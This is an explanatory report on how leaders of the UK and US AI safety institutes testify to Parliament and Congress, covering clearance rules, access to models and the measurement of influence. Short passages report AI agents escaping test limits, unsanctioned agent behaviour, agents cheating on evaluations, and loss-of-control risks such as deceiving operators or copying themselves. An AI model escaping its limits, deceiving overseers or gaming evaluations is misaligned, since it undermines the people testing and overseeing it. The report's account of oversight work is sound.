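# Testimony by AI Safety Institute Leaders to Parliament and Congress

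## What are the two institutes, and what does giving evidence to a committee involve?

The AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and study their risks. Both began in 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and depend on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build these models.

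Legislators have reason to want the leaders of these bodies as witnesses, because an official whose own staff have tested a model can tell a committee what it did without relying on the developer's account. When the British government founded its institute, most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results, according to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023).

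Both institutes have changed their names, and one has moved to a different department. "The UK institute" and "the US institute" below refer to each body regardless of its name at the time.

| Period | Name | Parent body | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Ian Hogarth, chair |
| November 2023 to February 2025 | AI Safety Institute | DSIT | Hogarth, chair; Oliver Ilott, director |
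| February 2025 to July 2026 | AI Security Institute | DSIT | Hogarth, chair; Ilott, then Adam Beaumont (interim director from autumn 2025) |
| From July 2026 | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Hogarth, chair (still in post in July 2026); Beaumont, then Henry de Zoete (director from August 2026) |
| **United States** | | | |
| 2023 to June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Commerce Department | Elizabeth Kelly (February 2024 to February 2025); successor not established |
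| June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | NIST | Not established before April 2026; Collin Burns (April 2026, under a week); Chris Fall (April to July 2026); Arvind Raman, acting (from July 2026) |
| From autumn 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST | Raman, acting |

### The UK institute

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team in DSIT that the technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired in 2023. The government announced the institute that November, around the time it hosted the first global AI Safety Summit. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". DSIT gave it three functions: testing advanced systems, doing basic research on AI safety, and sharing what it learned with policymakers, regulators, companies,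 other countries and the public.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expected the first tests to cover four areas. One was dual-use capabilities, which can help malicious users as readily as legitimate ones, for instance in chemistry, biology or hacking. Another was AI's effect on society, including biased outputs, manipulation and damage to trust in democratic institutions. Testers would also try to break the safeguards in companies' models. They would look for signs that people could lose control of a system, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

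DSIT also set limits on the institute's role. The institute is not a regulator, has no say over whether a company releases a model, and does not certify any system as safe. Its leaders can therefore tell a committee what their tests found and how far the tests can be relied on, but ministers decide how the government responds.

Hogarth stayed on as chair when the Taskforce became the institute, and a director ran it day to day. Oliver Ilott was the first director, and Adam Beaumont followed as interim director in autumn 2025. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the AI Security Institute's biography, *Adam Beaumont*. He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI who had helped set up the institute, replaced him, UKTN reported in *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

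The institute's place in government changed shortly before it got a new director. On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office (2026) announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that the prime minister was breaking up DSIT and moving the institute, along with responsibility for AI strategy, to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The announcement gives no date for the transfer, but by 18 November the AI Security Institute was describing itself on GOV.UK as part of the Cabinet Office. Hogarth disliked the upheaval, and Raconteur, in *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, reported his warning that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

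### The US institute

The US institute is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it in 2023, and Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024. Under her, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, to test their models before release. Kelly left in February 2025, weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Insurance Journal noted at the time that nobody knew what the new administration planned for the institute.

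It is hard to establish who led the centre over the following fourteen months. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) presented Andrew Kane as the centre's chief of staff, not its director. By its own account, NIST had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, for at least part of that time.

Collin Burns became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for less than a week, according to the French news site 24matins (2026), in *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July, with no public explanation. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would serve as acting head. NIST (2026) had announced Raman's own confirmation by the Senate only on 6 July. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

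Its current name follows from an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which the White House published on 29 September. The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents; Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The order does not change the statutes, as the legal summary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, on Mondaq, explains. Reuters used the centre's new name on 12 October, in a story that CNA ran as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, so the renaming probably happened between those dates. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms the name that the Associated Press used on 30 November.

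The US institute receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. That puts the UK institute's budget at roughly $80 million.

The US institute is housed at NIST, but its place in government is also less certain than that suggests. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters, relaying a report by the news website The Information, said that three senior officials were to move to the White House, and that the Commerce Secretary had months earlier invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, but both describe closer White House involvement in the centre. This matters for judging whose views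 a witness from the centre would be giving.

The Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This may be true only of its assessments of particular models, because NIST's list of recent news includes guidance from the renamed centre on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. But the entry is undated, so the guidance may have come out after the Associated Press story.

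### What changed in 2025

Peter Kyle, then the British science secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he set out what it meant in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, Kyle (2025) wrote; other programmes in his department dealt with those. It would concentrate on serious risks with a bearing on security, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, to carry out cyber-attacks, or to commit fraud and child sexual abuse. He gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and told it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. (Open models had been within its scope since 2023.)

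Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by an international group of experts, for the possibility that danger could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Research on loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's purpose, though the word "security" might seem to exclude it. Kyle did not mention manipulation or the effects of AI on democracy in the letter, though both had been in the 2023 plan.

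In a written statement to both Houses on the same day, which UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025), the government said the new name reflected priorities the team had always had. That is wrong about the founding plan, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four areas of testing. It may be more accurate about the work staff actually did, since DSIT had said only that early tests would "likely" cover those areas. The institute's powers did not change in February 2025, and it still could not regulate.

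In June 2025, the US Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reported that officials described the change as a shift towards innovation and standard-setting, while FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* called it a pivot away from "safety". ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quoted the Department complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

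Much of the testing work continued. NIST still directs the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. The focus is on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among NIST's examples, though the centre has written on its research blog about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, has said that it had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

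The larger difference is that the American centre serves industry. NIST now describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Its staff assess the AI systems of American adversaries for backdoors and foreign influence, and represent the United States abroad against what NIST calls burdensome and unnecessary regulation by other governments. Kyle did not give the UK institute a comparable job of defending an industry. "Narrower and more security-centred" therefore fairly describes the British change, but it leaves out the American centre's work for industry.

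### How committees take evidence

In the British Parliament, select committees do most of this work. These are cross-party groups of MPs or peers that examine a subject or a department. A select committee usually opens an inquiry by publishing its questions and inviting written evidence. Anyone may send evidence, and the committee normally publishes it. The committee then calls some people to give oral evidence by answering members' questions in a formal session, and a transcript follows. At the end, the committee agrees a report with conclusions and recommendations. The government is expected to publish a reply to each recommendation, normally within two months. Some sessions are not part of an inquiry and do not lead to a report.

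Most Commons select committees shadow a single department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to which Kyle wrote, shadowed DSIT, which the reorganisation of July 2026 abolished.

In Congress, committees take evidence mainly at hearings. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses the subject and most of the witnesses; the minority can usually invite at least one. A witness files a written statement beforehand, sums it up in about five minutes, and takes questions from members, who have roughly five minutes each. Members can send written questions afterwards, known as questions for the record, and the committee publishes the answers as part of the hearing record. These answers can matter more than the spoken ones because an agency has time to look things up and the five-minute limit doesn't apply.

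A congressional hearing need not lead to a report, and the administration does not have to reply formally to what the committee heard. But the committee may also have power over legislation. Unlike a parliamentary select committee, it can then amend a bill in a session called a markup and vote to send it forward. Select committee evidence can be followed in writing from the witness to the committee's recommendations and the government's reply. Testimony to Congress is more closely tied to lawmaking, but it is often harder to see how it affected a bill.

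Institutes can also inform legislators in less visible ways. A private briefing lets officials speak more freely, perhaps about unreleased models or sensitive findings, but it produces no public transcript. A British department normally submits written evidence under its own name, so readers may be unable to tell which passages came from the institute. Ministers and other officials often describe an institute's work in their own evidence.

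In this report, an appearance means that a named official of either institute, or of the Frontier AI Taskforce, answered questions in a formal public session of a legislative committee. This includes Hogarth's evidence as chair of the Taskforce, but not written submissions, answers to questions for the record, private briefings or closed sessions.

Evidence about an institute from someone outside it does not count either. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, testified at a House hearing that the centre should focus on standards, as MeriTalk reported. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs, that the UK institute thought AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them; WSOC-TV carried the Associated Press report.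 Committee members could not ask the institute's staff how they had reached that view.

Raman has been both director of NIST and acting head of the US institute since July 2026, so any testimony from him requires a judgement about which role he was speaking in.

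## Who decides whether an institute's leader testifies, and what may be said?

Committees in both countries choose whom to invite. But when that person works for the government, ministers or the administration can usually offer someone else, and they control much of what the witness may say.

### From invitation to answer in the British Parliament

British civil servants follow Cabinet Office guidance, known as the Osmotherly Rules, when a select committee wants to hear from them. The first version dates from 1980, according to the Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants*. The latest version on the government's page *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010) is the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). Parliament has never endorsed the rules, as Richard Vize noted in Civil Service World. They bind officials, but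 committees are free to disagree with them.

The rules are based on the principle that civil servants answer to ministers, who answer to Parliament. An official therefore gives evidence on behalf of a minister, under that minister's directions, and should not offer personal views on policy. For the UK institute, that minister is now probably Kanishka Narayan, the Minister for Artificial Intelligence.

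When a committee asks for a named official, the Cabinet Office expects the minister to try to grant the request. But the minister decides who can best represent the government, and may propose a different official, add a second one or offer to appear personally. If a committee asked for Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, the government could offer Narayan instead.

Parliament's exchanges about the institute often start with the minister. In February 2025 Kyle promised to keep both Houses up to date on the institute's work himself. In September 2026 the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan for an update on AI safety, including the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

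Select committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records" and can order a named official to attend. However, only the House as a whole can enforce the order or punish someone for contempt, and the government normally has a majority there. The Cabinet Office calls a forced appearance "very exceptional". The official would still be under ministerial instruction while giving evidence, so the power is much less useful for getting candid answers than for securing attendance.

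It is also of limited use against delay. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Liam Byrne (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request to meet.

The minister can clear written evidence and briefing material before a session. During the session, officials may explain what a policy is, why the government chose it and how well it has worked. They should avoid debating alternatives or revealing what they advised ministers. If members press further, officials should reply that the question is for the minister.

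These rules allow much of what a committee would want from the institute. De Zoete could describe what testers asked a model to do, how often it succeeded and how far he trusts the result. He would have to decline to say whether ministers should try to block the model's release, or whether they had turned down a request from him for legal powers.

Ministers can choose to make an institute's advice public, as Prime Minister Andy Burnham did with the AI Security Institute's. At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors wrote privately to him about their concerns (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham used the letter to describe the institute's view to the Liaison Committee and read parts of it aloud, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported. He also asked the institute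 to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### Civil servants, regulators and outside chairs

The institute has no statute of its own that would give its director duties to Parliament or protect him from ministerial direction, and ministers have not promised one. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. She did not mention new powers. When a peer asked about binding regulatory functions that October, Baroness Lloyd described the institute as committed to research.

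The head of a statutory regulator is in a stronger position. Parliament gives a regulator its powers by law, so its head can answer for decisions the regulator itself made. Many regulators are arm's-length bodies, which operate at some distance from ministers. The Cabinet Office expects staff of these bodies to follow the principles of the Osmotherly Rules too, but warns departments not to unduly influence the staff's evidence, because the House might treat that as contempt. It gives no such warning about a department's own officials, whose evidence ministers are entitled to direct.

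Committees can also question the government's candidates for certain public posts before they start work. The Cabinet Office's *Pre-appointment scrutiny by House of Commons select committees* (2013, last updated April 2026) lists these posts.

However, a body can answer a committee in its own name without being legally independent. In June 2026 the Treasury Committee wrote directly to the Financial Conduct Authority, a statutory regulator, in its *Correspondence to FCA on frontier AI models* (2026). The next month the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and is not a regulator, replied to the committee about frontier models in *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026). De Zoete also wrote to a parliamentary committee himself that September, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.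 He does not, however, have a legal position from which to contradict his minister.

Ian Hogarth's position is less clear, because the Osmotherly Rules don't specifically cover an outsider who chairs a team inside a department. An outside chair doesn't depend on the civil service for his career, so he probably has less to lose by disagreeing in public. Hogarth's warning about random reorganisations was the kind of comment on a government decision that a serving civil servant should avoid. MPs may hear franker evidence from such a chair, but his opinions don't commit the minister to anything.

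Committees can also seek evidence from former officials. The government prefers to send serving officials because former ones cannot represent a minister. A committee may still order a former director to attend, and the Cabinet Office expects that person to follow its guidance when discussing the old job.

### Clearance in Washington

Because the US institute is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, several officials senior to its head could testify instead or suggest a colleague.

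There are ordinary reasons to send the NIST director instead of the institute's leader. The director is Senate-confirmed and can speak for the whole agency's budget and for AI work outside the institute. The institute has also gone long periods without a settled leader. For a hearing on the president's AI policy, a White House official makes more sense to the administration, as when Michael Kratsios testified in January 2026. Members then hear from someone who has more authority over policy but knows less about the tests.

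Whoever testifies, officials normally have to clear the written statement first. The institute's draft would usually go through NIST and the Commerce Department, and then to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)* lists "legislative coordination and clearance" among OMB's major functions. It also points to a possible tension, since OMB must carry out the laws Congress passes but may act as the president's agent.

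OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (1979) sets out the procedure. An agency sends its draft testimony to OMB, if possible leaving at least five full working days for review. OMB consults other interested agencies and tries to settle disagreements. Agencies should not agree to testify on a bill on a date that leaves no time for this review. OMB's director wrote in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (Vought, 2025) that the process ensures the administration "speaks with one voice" on legislation. Answers to questions for the record also need clearance if they contain views on legislation.

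As worded, the requirement doesn't cover everything an institute might tell Congress. The circular defines testimony as written official views on a pending bill, and Vought refers to testimony "discussing or involving legislation". A statement that only reported a model's test results might fit neither description. An agency would be unwise to rely on this, because OMB (2019) described the circular as covering written testimony by executive branch officials, without mentioning a bill. A separate circular, A-11, governs the review of testimony about the budget.

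If OMB objects to an agency's views on a bill, the circular requires the agency to reconsider them but not to change them. Vought's memo seems stricter because it has OMB resolve any issues and make sure that testimony fits administration policy.

Spoken answers are harder to control than written statements. When an agency plans to give views on a bill without a written statement, OMB checks those views as far as time allows. The witness should then tell the committee what advice OMB gave, or that it gave none. For hearings after the president's budget had gone to Congress, OMB's *Communications with Congress and the Public and Clearance Requirements* (2000) asked witnesses to answer all questions frankly and completely but to avoid "volunteering personal opinions" at odds with the president's programme. A member could therefore try to get such an opinion by asking for it directly. The 2025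 edition still has a section on congressional testimony.

Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses, but the majority party normally controls that power, and a chair from the president's party has little incentive to use it against the administration. An act establishing the institute could give it more independence by requiring it to send testimony directly to Congress. Some agencies are already exempt from OMB clearance because the law requires this of them.

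### Security and confidential access

Even a witness with full permission to speak may know things that would be dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same. Other information belongs to the developers. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (October 2025) describes the deep access to their systems that developers have voluntarily given the UK institute.

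Under Cabinet Office procedures for sensitive evidence, a department can offer a confidential memorandum or arrange before a session for the committee to hear part of the evidence in private. If a member raises a confidential matter in public, the official should explain that any answer would have to be given in confidence and let the committee decide what to do. A minister must personally approve the release of material classified as secret or top secret, though classification alone is not a sufficient reason to refuse.

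A committee decides whether to publish the evidence it receives. Committees usually respect requests to keep material private, but they do not have to. This matters to a company that has lent the institute an unreleased model, because any promise of secrecy the institute makes does not bind Parliament.

It also matters because the company can refuse to lend its next model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give the UK institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

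Anthropic did not respond to ITPro, but Mint, citing a Politico report, quoted the company as saying the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". A likely reason, according to Politico, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure first. By 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) was reporting that the institute could lose access to further models from both companies.

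Anthropic had reason to take such a request seriously. In June the Commerce Department had ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

The British government's public response was calm. In a statement published in full in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Cabinet Office said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release. In his letter to the committee, De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access but wrote that the institute's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

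People seem to have been more worried in private. The Financial Times also quoted a British government source as saying that national security officials feared the institute might stop getting the newest models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the report, adds that there was alarm inside the institute. The source was anonymous, so this deserves some caution. But it fits the Osmotherly Rules, which would lead one to expect officials to give reassurance on the record and voice their worries privately.

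The institute had recently published a blog post about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Anthropic's earlier model, Mythos 5, so the case doesn't show that it keeps quiet to please developers. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 soon afterwards, but the reporting suggests it did so at the White House's request, not in retaliation. In October Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. The Press Association described this as a reversal of the White House ban after he had lobbied against it, in a story LBC published as *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. A director who speaks bluntly to MPs about access may therefore have to consider how Washington will react, as well as the companies.

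### Should institute leaders testify more independently?

The constitutional case for the British limits is that ministers are directly accountable to Parliament. Alice Lilly of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Vize that governments have always wanted to protect this principle. If de Zoete publicly disagreed with Narayan about whether to restrict a model, he could put heavy pressure on the policy without answering for its results. Ministers might also stop asking for frank advice if they expected officials to repeat it to a committee.

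Confidentiality also has a practical justification. Developers give institutes access voluntarily and might withdraw it if a director disclosed everything to one committee, which would leave the director with little to tell later committees.

Ministers, however, have an interest in how the institute's findings sound, and they did not carry out the tests. A minister can repeat the conclusion that a model is dangerous, but is unlikely to know how many times testers ran the experiment, or whether the model behaved differently when it could tell that they were watching. Legislators need a witness from the institute to answer those questions.

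The Commons Public Accounts Committee has tried to hold civil servants themselves to account for administrative failures. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, objected to its style, according to the Constitution Committee. The Institute for Government (2013) thought rewriting the Osmotherly Rules would not be enough on its own and wanted both departments and committees to change how they behaved.

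The two sides are closer on technical evidence than they appear. The rules already let officials testify to facts, so the bigger obstacle is the minister's right to send somebody else. The Cabinet Office has relaxed its approach for the "senior responsible owners" who run major government projects. A published appointment letter makes each of these civil servants accountable for carrying out a project, and they may tell a committee if a minister's intervention changed its cost or timetable. The government could give the institute's director a similar letter covering test methods and results, and leave questions about policy to ministers.

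That would help MPs learn more about the models the institute has tested, but it would not get the institute more models to test. A British law requiring developers to provide them might do so, but it would be hard to enforce against an American company whose government had forbidden it to comply.

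## How can testimony influence a legislature, and how can the influence be shown?

A committee can question a witness for two hours and then do what it would have done anyway. Anyone who claims that testimony had influence needs to say what it changed and where evidence of the change should appear.

### Ways testimony can matter

In the simplest case, a witness tells legislators a fact they didn't know. *Hearings on the Hill* (2024), by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, opens with an example from the first days of the coronavirus pandemic. A Senate committee called four witnesses to explain what the virus might do to public health and the world economy, although its chairman believed that most Americans were at low risk. If such a hearing informs members, they should afterwards say things they had not said before, and the committee's later documents should contain facts missing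 from its earlier ones.

A witness can also lend authority to a view that members already hold. For *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament*, Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017) surveyed or interviewed 157 people and followed two select committees and two bills. They found that parliamentarians and staff used research to scrutinise the government and form opinions, but also to back up existing views, look well informed and score points against opponents. Where testimony is used to back up an existing view, the evidence is that members held the position before the hearing and cited the witness in support of it afterwards. It is hard to tell from the committee's final report alone whether members did this or learned something from the witness.

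Testimony also puts a claim on the public record. Geddes (2018) points out in *Committee Hearings of the UK Parliament* that other committees, the House of Lords, the House of Commons Library and Parliament's own science office can draw on evidence that one committee has taken. A later citation of the transcript can show this influence, perhaps by someone who had no part in the original inquiry. The record also constrains witnesses, because an official who tells MPs that a test is reliable will have to explain a different answer the following year.

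An incomplete answer may also lead to follow-up questions, through a letter from the chair, a written question to a minister, questions for the record in Congress, or another hearing. These are easy to trace because they usually have a date and refer to the answer that prompted them. They show that a member was interested, but that interest often doesn't lead to further action.

Press coverage of testimony can put pressure on people who never read the transcript. If it does, there should be news stories that name the witness and, if the pressure worked, a reaction from a minister or a company. But the coverage may focus on the wrong parts of the evidence. According to PSA Parliaments' *What does evidence mean to MPs and officials* (2020), people often see hearings as a "theatrical performance", so witnesses have to present themselves and their evidence in ways politicians can easily take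 in. If a director spends ten minutes on the uncertainty in a test result and one sentence on the danger, the press will probably report the danger.

### How often do governments do what committees ask?

The best-known figures come from Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, who studied seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. As Geddes reports their results, governments accepted 40% of the committees' recommendations. The rate depended heavily on how much a committee was asking for:

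| Size of the change recommended | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Small | 55% |
| Medium | 31% |
| Large | 14% |

A committee can therefore raise its success rate by asking for less, or by recommending something the department was about to do. The figures also measure acceptance, which is only a promise in a government response. A department may accept a recommendation and then not carry it out, or reject one and quietly adopt it later.

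Benton and Russell argued that ministers are more likely to take up a select committee's recommendation if it rests on evidence, especially if the committee adds something original to what is already known. A committee that repeats the UK institute's findings is unlikely to tell ministers anything new, because the institute's staff work for the government and ministers can learn the findings from them directly. The committee can still make the findings harder to ignore, because the public then knows that the government is aware of them.

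Much of a committee's influence comes from outside its recommendations. The Institute for Government used more than forty interviews to study how the Defence Committee, the Home Affairs Committee and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards affected government. It identified six sources of committee influence and advised committees to put more time into the "softer" ones. For instance, officials may improve a failing programme because they expect questions about it. If they do so before the hearing, the transcript will contain a reassuring answer but no sign that the committee prompted the change.

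Researchers cannot count on departments to admit that a hearing influenced them. The Institute for Government observed that a government gains little from an evaluation that credits parliamentary committees with its improvements. A department's denial is therefore weak evidence that a hearing had no influence.

### Who gets heard, and what do they add?

Geddes also counted who gave oral evidence to 24 Commons committees in the 2013–14 session. The committees held 1,238 hearings with 3,225 witnesses, of whom 36.8% were civil servants or other public-sector staff and 8.1% were from higher education. The data are old, but they suggest that MPs are not generally reluctant to hear from officials, so if they seldom hear from the UK institute, there is probably another reason.

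He combined the count with 43 interviews and 14 weeks of observation in the Commons committee office, which explain why appearing in person is worthwhile. Several interviewees admitted that they had no time to read hundreds of written submissions, so staff often did it instead. Members were more likely to turn up to hear witnesses. One MP told him that a committee could not rely on evidence it had not taken itself, and that the choice of witnesses mattered because members wanted to get a certain "flavour" across. Choosing witnesses this way makes influence harder to show, because if a committee picks them for what they are likely to say, its report will agree with them even if nobody learned anything.

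Congress has the same difficulty, and the evidence there covers a much longer period. *How Are Politicians Informed*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Federal officials were the largest group, at about a quarter of all witnesses. Committees invited more officials, think tanks and universities when a hearing had no bill attached. When there was a bill, they turned more to trade associations, labour unions and membership organisations, whose evidence could show how much support the bill had and help to make the case for it. Someone from the US institute is therefore more likely to testify while a committee is still exploring a subject. Testimony has the best chance of changing minds at that stage, but the gap between the hearing and any law is also longer, and many other people will give their views in the meantime.

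To find out what the different groups contributed, Ban and colleagues used House transcripts from ten Congresses to measure the share of each witness's words that were associated with analysis. Officials and researchers had the highest shares. In a typical testimony of about 1,900 words, an official used about 32 more of these words than an ordinary citizen did. The measure is crude because it doesn't distinguish sound analysis from bad or show whether any member took notice.

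Party politics also affects who gets invited. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, officials' share of witnesses at legislative hearings fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about 7.5% of its average level. Think tanks and universities gained about two points. The effect was concentrated in subjects the president had made a priority. Republicans controlled the House under Joe Biden in 2023 and 2024 and under Donald Trump from January 2025, so this pattern alone would suggest that House committees became slightly more likely to invite the US institute after the change of president. An effect this small could easily be undetectable in the few hearings where the institute would be an obvious witness.

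A committee also needs some expertise of its own to make use of outside experts. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology since 1972. At the committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses from think tanks and universities then fell by at least 24% relative to its earlier level. Ban and colleagues suggest that these committees had lost the people who knew which experts to call. The estimate is based on only two affected committees, so its size is uncertain, but one of them was the House science committee, which oversees NIST.

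British committees face a milder version of this. Geddes (2023), in *Good Evidence*, found that committee staff were under constant time pressure and that some officials thought they lacked training in using quantitative data. Kenny and colleagues found that people in Parliament generally did not distinguish between types of research. When 88 of them ranked what made them read or use research, the credibility of the source came first, although it was unclear how they judged credibility. Committees may therefore believe a claim because the institute making it has a good reputation, whether the claim rests on hundreds of test runs or on a director's hunch.

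### Five levels of uptake

Influence is so hard to see directly that it helps to begin with the more modest question of how far a claim spread after the witness made it. The claim can appear at five points.

An invented example shows how to grade them. The director of an AI safety institute tells a select committee that her staff got past the safeguards of four AI models, each within six hours. The committee's report contains this passage: "The director told us that testers had defeated the safeguards of four models within six hours. We conclude that current safeguards will not stop a determined user. The government should require developers to publish the results of their safeguard tests." The government replies that it accepts the recommendation in principle and will consult. Two years later, Parliament passes an act that requires developers to send their results confidentially to a regulator.

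| Level | What has to be there | Grade in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | The committee attributes the claim to the witness | Yes |
| Adopted as a finding | The committee asserts the claim in its own voice | Yes, but more broadly than she put it |
| Turned into a recommendation | The committee asks for an action that depends on the claim | Yes, though she had not proposed this action |
| Accepted by government | The reply commits the government to the action | Partly: it promises only to consult |
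| Enacted | A law contains the action | Partly: developers must report, but not publish |

Readers most often miss the difference between the first two levels. A committee endorses a claim when it writes "we conclude", but not when it writes "the director told us", since it may quote a witness in order to disagree. In the example, the committee also extended the claim from four models to safeguards in general, though the director's evidence supports only the narrower version.

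A claim can skip levels. A committee may base a recommendation on an official's evidence without naming the official, and a member of Congress may add a provision to a bill after a hearing that produced no report. The fourth level has no real counterpart in Washington because the administration doesn't have to reply to a committee. The best substitute there is usually a change in what an agency does. Some accepted recommendations need no legislation. If a department spends more on testing, as a committee asked, the claim stays at the fourth level, with a note that the government did what it had agreed to do.

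### Telling influence from coincidence

The levels show where a claim ended up, but not whether the witness was responsible. Three mistakes are common when judging whether a witness had influence.

A committee can cite testimony that didn't influence it, though people most often treat a citation as proof of influence. Suppose the chair of the imaginary committee had been saying for a year that safeguards didn't work, and the committee would have reached that conclusion without the director's evidence. Its report could still cite her. If a draft from before the hearing lacks the conclusion and the next draft has it, the hearing becomes a much better explanation. In Congress, researchers can compare the published versions of a bill from before and after a hearing or a markup. This comparison is harder at Westminster, because select committees keep their early drafts private and normally publish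 only the amendments that members put to a vote.

Interviews, particularly with the staff who did the drafting, can fill some of the gap. They have their own bias, because witnesses like to think their testimony mattered and members prefer to believe they made up their own minds. An account is more convincing from someone with nothing to gain by it, such as a member who admits that the testimony changed a position they had defended in public.

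The committee may also have taken a point from another witness. An inquiry into AI may hear from developers, academics, regulators and campaigners, and several of them may say that safeguards are weak. Crediting the director therefore requires reading all of the evidence, including the written submissions, and checking who made the point first. The general conclusion doesn't help identify the source because anyone could have supplied it, but a specific detail can. If "within six hours" appears in her testimony and nowhere else, the committee got that detail from her.

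Even distinctive wording is limited evidence that testimony had influence when the witness's institute publishes its work. The committee's staff could have taken the six-hour figure from a report on the institute's website, which would show that the institute had influence but not that the testimony did. The influence can be attributed to the hearing only if the detail first came out there, ideally in answer to a member's question.

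The remaining error, overlooking private briefings, tends to hide influence. Committees learn a good deal outside formal sessions. By Geddes's count, Commons committees made 640 visits away from Westminster between 2010 and 2015. An institute may have privately explained its findings at length to a legislator who never heard it testify, and counting appearances would miss this. A public session may also only repeat what members had already learned in private, in which case counting appearances would give the hearing too much credit.

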